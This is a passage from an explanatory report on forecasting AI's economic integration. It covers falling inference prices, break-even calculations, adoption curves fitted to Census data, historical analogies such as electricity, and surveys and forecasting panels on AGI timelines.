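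These figures describe models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Prices fell more slowly when Gundlach and colleagues included all models. The rate also depends on performance. On the science test, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the cost of reaching a given level of performance fell by an average factor of 13 a year across five benchmarks. For example, the cost of answering one science question at a 75% score fell from about 30 cents to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. The price of a newly reached level of performance falls by a factor of 75 a year at first, but by a factor of only 4.7 a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can charge extra for a new ability until competitors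 catch up. Because the fall slows, a forecaster who extrapolates from its first few months will predict that AI becomes cheaper than human work sooner than it does.

The cheapest model that passes a test may not be good at the work the test is meant to represent. Developers may optimise models for well-known benchmarks, as Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* notes in its account of the Epoch AI research behind the 13-fold figure.

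Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used a broader measure of quality and found that prices fell much more slowly. Zhu estimated the price per token at constant capability, using 21,024 list prices and a capability score based on 64 benchmarks. Between January 2025 and July 2026, this price fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. In the central estimate, the whole decline happened in 2025, and the price showed no clear change in the first seven months of 2026.

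The prices of individual models fell by only 7% a year over the whole period. Developers mostly pass on improvements by releasing better models at similar prices, so a buyer has to switch models to benefit.

The price per task may not fall with the price per token, because reasoning models can use many more tokens. Zhu estimated the change in price per completed task, but every interval included zero, so the data don't establish whether prices kept falling or stopped. The token counts came from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all the earlier months. The data also included only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Epoch AI's study, too few to test its result.

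Zhu estimates a slower price decline partly because he averages over all the models on sale, while the other two studies follow the cheapest way to reach a score. This doesn't explain the whole difference, because when Zhu followed the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, the price per token still fell by only 37% to 57% a year, depending on the level. The studies also cover different periods, and a model can improve more on one benchmark than it does in general.

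The choice of estimate greatly changes the date. The table applies each rate to the $200 run and the $20 worker. It also has a row for improvements in chips alone, using Epoch AI's figure of 49% more performance per dollar each year.

| Rate at which the run gets cheaper | Years to break-even, no checking | Years with $15 of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 7% a year: the same models, Zhu | over 30 | over 50 |
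| Chip improvement alone | 5.8 | 9.3 |
| 40% a year: constant capability, per token, Zhu | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| 5 times a year: low end, Gundlach and colleagues | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 10 times a year: high end, Gundlach and colleagues | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 13 times a year, Roodman and Bye | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The faster rates apply to a firm whose task resembles a benchmark and that always switches to the cheapest adequate model. A firm that needs broad ability, or that tests every new model for months before using it, should expect a slower rate.

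### Hardware, software and competition

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated why prices fell. They used open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run them. Companies that sell access to these models compete with one another, which should keep prices close to the cost of computing, so a fall in price is mainly due to better technology. After dividing out the improvement in hardware, Gundlach and colleagues found a remaining price drop of about a factor of 3 a year, which they attribute to algorithms. They attribute the faster fall in the price of closed models to shrinking profit margins.

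If the total fall is a factor of 5 to 10 a year, algorithms account for half to two thirds of it on a logarithmic scale. Chips that improve by 49% a year would account for a sixth to a quarter, and competition would account for the rest. This split is rough because "algorithms" includes everything the other two causes don't explain, such as better training data and distillation.

Hardware may contribute more than this suggests. Running a large model depends on memory and links between chips, as well as arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include growth from buying more chips, so neither measures price, but the difference suggests that chips are improving faster at running agents than at plain arithmetic.

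Price declines caused by competition are the least dependable to extrapolate, because competition can eliminate a profit margin only once. Developers can sell below cost while investors cover the losses, but prices may rise when the money runs out. Zhu warns that subsidies and strategic pricing may make list prices very different from costs.

### Why new abilities start out expensive

Old abilities are getting cheaper, but the best models cost more and more to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models on benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because developers built larger models that reasoned for longer. Roughly half of the progress on the science test coincided with higher spending per run. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run one version of its o3 model on a set of puzzles.

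The philosopher Toby Ord objects that graphs of time horizons leave out this cost. By his figures, models have grown 4,000-fold in seven years, and the number of times they run during a task has grown about 100,000-fold. The length of the tasks, measured in human working time, has grown only several thousandfold, from a few seconds to a few hours. The computation used for each hour of human work has therefore risen enormously, although each operation has become cheaper.

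Epoch AI's reply to Ord, *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, agrees that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible partly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, which cost more. But it points out that there is little data and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since the first reasoning models.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that frontier models do tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this percentage has not risen as the tasks have got longer. The true percentage is higher if the tasks with cost data tend to be the cheaper ones, but it would have to be many times higher before the price of running the model became the main obstacle to using it.

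At 3% of the human cost, AI can attempt a $100 task for $3. If half the attempts fail, having a person redo them adds an average of $50 per task, which leaves $47 for checking before AI stops being cheaper. Free compute would raise that to $50, while raising the success rate from 50% to 90% would raise it to $87. For tasks like these, cheaper hardware can do little more to make AI cheaper than human work, unless developers can use it to make models more reliable.

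Reliability is still a problem in ordinary work. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported testing six leading models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own staff. None met the standard it expects of an employee. Epoch AI is only one small employer, and its work is unusual, but the result suggests that many firms will still need people to check and correct AI output after the models become cheap to run.

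### From single tasks to the whole economy

A break-even calculation takes the price of AI as given, but that price depends on how much companies invest, and investment depends on the revenue AI can generate. Epoch AI's *GATE* model is designed to calculate price and investment together, with part of the output from automation reinvested in AI. Its inputs include assumptions about chips, algorithms and how much effective compute it takes to automate a given share of work.

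Genewein and colleagues assumed that spending would keep growing 2.5 times a year, whereas *GATE* calculates investment inside the model. It includes adjustment costs, which make very fast expansion more expensive and keep investment from jumping to its final level. For the wider economy, it uses a semi-endogenous growth model, in which growth comes from research but new ideas get harder to find, so research effort has to keep increasing to sustain growth. Automation can speed up growth by supplying some of that effort.

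The model produces scenarios rather than a single predicted date. Users can change the assumptions or add policies on a website and see how automation, investment and output respond. Early automation brings later automation forward because it pays for more compute. The strength of this effect depends on how much more compute the remaining tasks need, which is the quantity Cotra had to guess. If a user enters a low requirement, the model will show rapid automation, but that result is not independent evidence that rapid automation will happen.

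*GATE* has a fixed list of work tasks, so it can't include jobs that AI creates, such as checking AI output. In the example of the $20 worker, $20 of checking prevented automation at any price of compute, so leaving out such work could make automation happen too fast in the model.

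## Estimating adoption from growth curves and past technologies

Firms can take years to start using AI even when they have a good financial reason to. Some forecasters therefore estimate directly when AI will spread, instead of relying on chip trends and prices. They either fit a curve to the number of users so far or look at how long earlier technologies took to spread. Both methods work better for predicting adoption than for predicting AI's integration into routine work.

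### The logistic curve

New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining non-users become scarce. The simplest formula for this S-shape is the logistic curve:

F(t) = c ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

F is the share of firms that use the technology at time t. The ceiling, c, is the share that will ever use it, and k sets how fast it spreads. The midpoint, t₀, is the date when F reaches half the ceiling and growth is fastest.

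Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, applies this curve to the automation of work. He models capability and adoption separately, then multiplies the share of tasks that AI can do by the share of those tasks that firms have automated. In the middle of his assumed range, AI can eventually do 60% of tasks and firms automate 80% of these, so at most 48% of tasks are automated. Chen presents the model as a stress test for the economy, not a forecast, and neither percentage comes from adoption data.

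It is hard to estimate a technology's adoption ceiling from adoption data until growth begins to slow. On a logistic curve, the share of adopters F grows at a proportional rate of k × (1 − F/c), where k is the initial growth rate and c is the ceiling. When 5% of firms use a technology, 1 − F/c is 0.95 if the ceiling is 100% and 0.90 if it is 50%. A slightly larger k makes up the difference, so both curves fit the early data about equally well.

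The ceiling can also move. In *Toward a new AI winter?*, Roman and Bertolotti (2026) model technologies whose ceilings rise as related ones develop. If this is realistic, a ceiling fitted to firms' chatbot use may be too low once those firms can buy agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves.

### The Bass model

The logistic curve can't explain how a technology gets its first users, because growth is zero when F is zero. In 1969 the marketing researcher Frank Bass published a model that allows for people who adopt without copying anyone:

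dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Here F is the fraction of eventual users who have adopted, so the share of the whole population that has adopted is F times the ceiling. The left side is the rate at which F rises. On the right, 1 − F is the fraction still to adopt, and p + qF is the rate at which they adopt. The coefficient of innovation, p, represents adoption in response to things like advertising or news. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how strongly existing users influence the rest.

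Suppose p is 0.03 and q is 0.38 per year, which are fairly typical values for consumer products. At launch, eventual users adopt at a rate of 3% a year. Once half of them have adopted, the rest adopt at 22% a year (0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5), which adds 11 percentage points a year to F. New adoptions peak after ln(q/p) ÷ (p + q), or about six years. If p is zero, the model becomes a logistic curve with k equal to q.

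AI may have an unusually high p, because software companies add it to products that people already use. Rapid early growth could then come from a few large product updates, in which case it would be a poor guide to how fast AI spreads afterwards. The model doesn't make the ceiling easier to estimate, because the forecaster also has to fit p.

### When half of American firms will use AI

The US Census Bureau collects unusually frequent data for such a forecast. Every two weeks it asks a large sample of businesses whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, puts the share that did at 17.3% in mid-November 2025 and 24.6% in early October 2026.

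To fit a logistic curve, the forecaster chooses a ceiling c and converts each adoption share F into ln(F ÷ (c − F)), which rises by the growth rate k each year. With a ceiling of 100%, this value goes from −1.56 to −1.12 in 0.88 years, so k is about 0.50. At that rate, it reaches zero, where half of firms use AI, 2.2 years after the second observation.

| Assumed ceiling | October 2027 | October 2028 | Half of firms use AI |
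|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 35% | 47% | end of 2028 |
| 75% | 34% | 45% | spring 2029 |
| 50% | 33% | 40% | never |

The three forecasts for October 2027 are within about two points of each other. The share fell by 1.4 points between two consecutive surveys in early 2026, so another year of data may not be enough to tell these ceilings apart. The data do count against a much lower ceiling, such as 30%. With that ceiling, growth should have been slowing throughout, because the share was already above the 15% midpoint. Instead, the share rose by 2.2 points in the first 24 weeks and 5.1 points in the next 22.

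Even if the ceiling is 100%, the estimated date is unstable. With data only up to late July 2026, when the share was 21.8%, the same calculation gives August 2029. Adding the next ten weeks of data makes the date about eight months earlier. Rounding the November and July shares to 17% and 22% is alone enough to move the August 2029 date to April 2029.

Changes in the survey question also make the trend harder to interpret. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and a little under 10% of firms said yes that September. Most of the jump to 17.3% therefore came from the broader question. On 19 October 2026 the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The share of firms answering that they did not know rose from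 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. The share answering yes slipped to 24.2%, then rose to 25.0% in the next survey. The new term may have confused some firms, but nobody has established that it caused the change in answers.

Forecasters can also use surveys of firms' plans. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months. Actual use was 20.6% in mid-June and 25.0% at the start of November, so firms were close but a little too cautious. In 2023 they were too optimistic. According to a U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis paper described by TechInformed, firms expected AI use to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. Firms' plans are useful for forecasting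 the next two quarters, but they don't show when adoption will become widespread.

### Why surveys disagree about adoption

The share of firms that use AI can differ greatly from the share of the economy that does, because firms vary so much in size. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employees account for more than half of all workers. Large firms also use AI more. In Willison's averages of the Census results to early October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine.

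Surveys from the end of 2025 give very different figures depending on what they count:

| Measure, United States | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI, Census | 18% |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Workers whose firms use AI, according to executives | 78% |
| Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Workers who use it at work every day | 12% |

The weighted Census figure comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, and the others come from Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve note. Allen thinks the gaps probably come mostly from differences in who the surveys sample and whether they count firms or people. But weighting the Census answers by employment raises the adoption rate only from 18% to 32%, far short of the 78% that executives reported. Other explanations Allen mentions, such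 as question wording and pressure on executives to say they use AI, probably matter a good deal too.

The choice of measure can change a forecast by years. In the survey of workers, the share using generative AI at work rose from 31.0% to 40.7% in the year to November 2025, and the share using it daily rose from 9.1% to 12%. If both shares follow a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, use at work would reach 50% by October 2026, but daily use would not reach 50% until the spring of 2032. Daily use is closer to integration, although it includes people who use a chatbot only for small tasks, such as tidying up an email each morning.

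### Why factories had to be redesigned

The historical method assumes that a new technology will take about as long to reach a given stage of use as an earlier one did. Forecasters most often choose electricity for the comparison, largely because of work by the economic historian Paul David. According to David (1990), electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, almost two decades after Edison opened his first central power stations. Their share took roughly two more decades to reach 50%.

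David pointed out that 1900 was as long after Edison's lamp and power stations as 1990 was after the first memory chips and microprocessors. So although computers had not yet raised productivity much, they still might.

The design of factory buildings was a major reason for the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from them to each machine. Managers had to place machines near a shaft regardless of the order of the work, and the whole system turned even when only a few machines were in use. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and left the rest alone. In *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, Buteau summarizes David's work and notes that this change produced almost no measurable gain in productivity.

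Larger gains came when each machine got its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces this change between 1880 and 1930. Devine found that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output manufacturers got from the same capital and labour. Without heavy overhead shafts, they could build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange machines in the order of the work.

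Taking full advantage of electric power usually required a new factory. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* quotes David's explanation that replacing serviceable plants designed for water and steam was unprofitable. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, connect the surge in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War to the new kind of factory.

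Electricity's rise from 5% to 50% in 20 years implies a k of about 0.15 on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. The Census data give about 0.50, so AI seems to be spreading more than three times as fast. At electricity's speed, half of American firms would use AI in 2034 instead of at the end of 2028. But this comparison probably overstates the difference, because David's percentages measure the share of work done by electric motors, whereas the Census Bureau counts any firm that used AI at least once in two weeks.

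### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson turned this kind of delay into a model in their 2021 paper on the productivity J-curve. To benefit from a new technology, firms have to train staff, redesign jobs and reorganise their records. The results are a form of capital, but official statistics mostly don't count them. Statisticians therefore miss some of what firms produce while they are reorganising, and some of what they use in production afterwards. In simplified form,

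measured productivity growth ≈ true growth − a × growth of uncounted investment + b × growth of uncounted capital

where a is the size of the uncounted investment relative to output and b is the share of income that the uncounted capital earns. At first, investment grows quickly and measured productivity looks too low. Later, investment levels off while firms use the capital they have built up, and productivity growth looks too high.

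For example, suppose a firm has 100 employees and ten of them spend a year redesigning how it works. If output depends only on the number of people doing the ordinary work, measured productivity falls by 10% that year. The redesign then lets the 100 employees produce 15% more than they originally did. Measured productivity rises by 28% from that low, although the lasting improvement is only 15%. A graph of productivity over time looks roughly like the letter J.

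Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that counting intangible investments related to computer hardware and software would make American productivity 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than official figures show. Their model explains why a useful technology can have disappointing results at first, but it can't predict when the technology will be integrated unless the forecaster knows how much reorganisation it requires. Firms that waste money on a useless technology would also see disappointing results at first.

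### Adoption lags across countries

A single case such as electricity may not be typical. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They fitted a growth model to each technology's record of use and used the shape of the record to infer how long after the technology's invention a country had adopted it. The lag averaged 45 years but varied widely between technologies and countries, and newer technologies spread faster. A later study for the World Intellectual Property Organization, *How do new technologies diffuse*, extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years.

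Neither average is a good forecast for AI. Both include poor countries that adopted old technologies very late, so they are probably too long for AI in rich countries. They also count from a technology's invention, and AI has no obvious invention date. Counting 45 years from the perceptron, an early neural network from 1958, gives 2003, while counting from the Transformer, introduced in 2017, gives 2062.

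An adoption lag also doesn't measure how much people use a technology once it arrives. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that poor countries were catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies, but falling further behind in how widely they used them. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) concluded that technologies don't spread along a logistic S-curve when researchers measure the amount of use as well as the number of users. A logistic curve may therefore give a reasonable estimate of when most firms will have tried AI, but there is less reason to trust it for forecasting AI's integration into society.

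AI is already spreading unevenly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A forecast date for AI's integration into US society may be decades too early for other places.

### The case for slow integration

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument for a slow timeline in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, individuals adopting those products, and AI spreading more slowly through organisations and institutions. They argue that faster progress in methods doesn't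 automatically speed up the later stages, because there are limits to how fast people and institutions can change.

Safety is the main constraint on adoption where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool made by Epic, a medical records company, to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospital use it missed two thirds of cases and gave many false alarms. Hospitals and regulators have good reason to ask for evidence from real use, which takes time to collect. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation to keep slowing adoption in such areas. Where safety matters less, firms still have to reorganise before they see large gains, as factory owners did.

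In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptical about claims of record-breaking adoption. About 40% of American adults in a 2024 survey had used generative AI, but according to the essay this amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. People adopted personal computers more slowly, but computers were expensive, while anyone with a phone could try a chatbot for free.

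This argument is strong for hospitals, courts and power stations, but less convincing for the many office tasks where a mistake does little harm and a person can easily correct it. The comparison with past technologies also assumes that the obstacles are similar, but most firms can adopt AI without abandoning a building.

### The case for fast integration

Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies because it runs on existing digital infrastructure and people can use it by typing or speaking, without special training. Electricity took over 30 years to reach farm households after it reached cities, and personal computers took about 20 years to spread from their first buyers to most American homes. The internet took around five years to reach the adoption level that AI reached in two. Anthropic sells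 AI, but these comparisons come mostly from academic studies.

They also argue, crediting the economist Anton Korinek, that AI might speed up its own spread. In the past, skilled workers had to find out how to use each new technology, such as how to redesign a factory around electric motors. An AI agent can help with its own adoption by writing the code that connects it to a firm's records, explaining the new system to staff and suggesting how to reorganise the work. If reorganisation was what delayed electricity, a technology that helps with it could have a much shorter J-curve.

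The size of this effect depends on why reorganisation is slow. AI can supply technical knowledge quite cheaply, but it can't easily settle which department loses staff, persuade a regulator or take legal responsibility for a mistake.

### Use and integration in 2025 and 2026

People have adopted AI much faster than forecasts based on electricity or the personal computer would have predicted. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025.

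Anthropic's usage data also show people handing more work to Claude, its chatbot. The share of conversations in which users gave it a complete task rose from 27% to 39% in about eight months of 2025. Businesses that connected Claude to their own software automated tasks in 77% of uses. However, these businesses were early adopters that had already decided to build AI into their systems, so the figure doesn't measure how common such systems are.

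Appel and colleagues also found that the tasks businesses automated most often tended to cost more than the rarer ones, which suggests that price was not the businesses' main concern. If so, cheaper hardware will speed up adoption less than a break-even calculation implies. They found too that complex tasks require a lot of background information, which many firms keep scattered or have never written down. Some firms may need to modernise their data and reorganise before AI is much use to them. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, even though it comes from an AI company.

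AI use is already common in firms, but it has had little reported effect on their results. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Executives who used AI themselves averaged only 1.5 hours a week. The surveyed executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which is less than half a percent a year.

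More recent surveys also show adoption running ahead of integration. McKinsey reported in August 2026 that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that among 2,473 small businesses that had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. These owners are probably more open to new methods than most, since the Census figure for small firms is below 25%.

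The flat profit figure fits the early part of a J-curve, in which firms pay for reorganisation before they benefit. It also fits a simpler explanation, that many of the agents aren't yet reliable enough to be worth much. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know how much firms are spending on reorganisation and whether those that spend more do better a few years later.

Programming is a useful test of fast adoption, because programmers know the tools well, already work on computers and mostly don't need a regulator's permission. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check the code and find people who want the product, and these steps may now limit output. If so much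 of the gain is lost between writing code and releasing it, delays will probably be even longer in most other work.

Health care has adopted AI quickly by the Census measure. In early October 2026, 27.6% of health and social care businesses said they used it, slightly more than businesses in general. Nursing and residential homes used it at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services. But the measure counts a clinic that uses AI only to draft letters the same as one that uses it to diagnose patients.

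Medical work has changed much more slowly than some AI researchers expected. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025, American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places, as Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress*. Software can now match radiologists at some narrow tasks in tests, but it often does worse on scans from hospitals that were not in its training data. Radiologists also spend much of their time on other work, such as talking to patients and colleagues, and insurers and regulators have been reluctant to let software make a diagnosis alone.

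## Dates from surveys and forecasters

Hinton's prediction about radiologists was one person's judgement. Surveys and forecasting panels combine many people's judgements into a date, without requiring a theory of how hardware leads to ability. But the date depends heavily on how the organisers word the question and process the answers. Most of the questions are also about what AI will be able to do rather than when people will use it.

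### How a survey turns answers into a date

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four surveys of AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) describes the third, which ran in autumn 2023. Grace and her colleagues invited people who had published in the previous year at six leading venues for AI research, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, took part.

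The main question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents answered in a fixed-probability format, stating how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half answered in a fixed-year format, giving the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years.

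The two formats produce different dates, though they should produce the same ones. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) examined the raw answers. The median respondent expected a 50% chance within 20 years in the fixed-probability format, but only a 30% chance within 20 years in the fixed-year format. After processing, the fixed-probability answers give a wait of 17 years and the fixed-year answers 34. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weighted them equally.

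To combine the answers, they fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a curve that rises smoothly from 0% towards 100%, with a shape that depends on two numbers. They then averaged the curves:

combined probability by year t = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) ÷ n

Here F₁(t) is the first person's probability that the event will have happened by year t, and n is the number of people. The headline date, 2047, is the year when the combined probability reaches 50%.

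Averaging the years directly would not work, because a few people enter enormous numbers. On a related question about automating all occupations, the median answer for the number of years until a 50% chance was 70, and the mean was 784,000.

A curve with only two adjustable numbers often can't pass through three points. In Adamczewski's example, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%. More flexible curves hardly changed the combined result. The choice between the mean and the median of the probabilities matters more. If three people give 5%, 10% and 90% for some year, the mean is 35% and the median is 10%. Adamczewski uses the median but has very little confidence that it is better.

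A single date also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. When asked for the chance of the event within 40 years, about one in seven said 10% or less, and about as many said 95% or more. Yet only 10% of those asked thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the date.

### Two similar questions, 69 years apart

Grace and colleagues asked a smaller group of respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which they called full automation of labour. The combined date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for machines that beat people at every task. Yet occupations are made up of tasks, so such machines should be able to do every occupation too, or very nearly.

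Both questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." If respondents followed it, the time firms would need to deploy the machines explains none of the gap. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless attribute the gap to deployment, writing that the later date requires economic deployment as well as capability. Some respondents may have ignored the instruction and imagined firms replacing their staff, which Grace and colleagues list as one possible explanation.

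They also list several explanations based on how they asked the questions. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated dates for four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and named a job that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate may have led them to give later dates. People may also picture physical work when they think of an occupation, but not when they think of a task. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

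Grace and colleagues don't know how much each of these contributed, because the questions they gave the two groups of respondents differed in all these ways at once. Separating the effect of deployment from that of wording would require a survey that changes one feature of the question at a time.

The size of the gap also depends on using 50% as the threshold. The dates for a 10% chance are 2027 and 2037, only ten years apart. When Adamczewski reran the original method, the combined probability for occupations reached 20% in 2051 and 50% in 2110, but didn't reach 80% until 2843. Many respondents thought full automation by 2100 was almost certain and many others thought it was almost impossible, so the average probability rises very slowly around that time. A small change in the answers can move the 50% date by decades.

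So 2116 is not a forecast of when AI will be integrated into society, and the 69 years between 2047 and 2116 are not an estimate of how long that will take. Adamczewski suggests combining the two questions, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Combining them doesn't resolve the inconsistency, but it stops people from quoting whichever date they prefer. He found that 2047 has had far more publicity than 2116.

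### How the researchers' dates have moved

The surveys from 2016 onwards used very similar questions:

| Answers collected | All tasks, 50% chance | All occupations, 50% chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2138 date comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which gives it as 122 years after the survey. The last row comes from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts published the fourth survey in September 2026, 21 months after respondents answered it. They answered about three months after OpenAI released the first reasoning models, before most of the progress that followed. Only 10% of the people invited replied, and AI Impacts kept 1,580 responses after removing those from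 people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because they now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

The forecast date for AI doing all tasks barely moved in six years, then came forward by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Forecasts for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, came forward by only one year on average between those two surveys. If researchers had based the distant date on their expectations for nearer milestones, the two would probably have moved more closely together. The launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the surveys may simply have made human-level AI feel more possible.

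Grace and colleagues also asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade if there had been half as much of any one of five inputs. Respondents thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most, and less work by researchers or less progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. The differences were modest, and Grace and colleagues read the answers as evidence against the view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress. The evidence is weak, though, because the many answers of 0% or 100% suggest that some people misunderstood the question.

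### Forecasting panels and platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry, and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records at predicting events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a survey from April and May 2026. The paper defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

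The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median for superforecasters is 2047.

People often quote the 2050 date without its condition. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance must reach 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional date is around 2057. This estimate is approximate because the published figures are medians of separate answers.

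The panel also forecasts how its own members will judge AI progress, which isn't the same as forecasting the progress itself. According to a commenter on the forum post *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to correct an earlier report that confused the two. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The institute had presented this as a 23% chance of the scenario itself, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated that version on his blog. The two figures could differ a great deal, because a forecaster who is sure that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

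Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter and revise forecasts, has two long-running questions about when AGI will arrive. The first is about a "weakly general" system, which must pass a set of tests that includes a conversation test and an old video game. The second requires a system to pass a longer conversation test, score high on exam and programming questions, and assemble a model car. On 26 July 2026, the site's list of AGI questions showed forecasts of August 2028 for the first and October 2032 for the second.

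| Who was forecasting, and when | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a list of tests, including a physical one | 2032 |

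Most of the difference between Metaculus and the expert panel probably comes from their definitions. A system could pass every test on the Metaculus list and still be worse than a good accountant at accountancy. But definitions don't explain all the differences between forecasts. The researchers' date is earlier than the panel's, even though their question covers physical work and the panel's doesn't.

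AGI may already exist under a looser definition. The Romanian site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a poll that asked 103 researchers about systems that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. In October 2026, 22% thought such systems existed and another 24% expected them within two years. We can't infer much about researchers in general from such a small sample.

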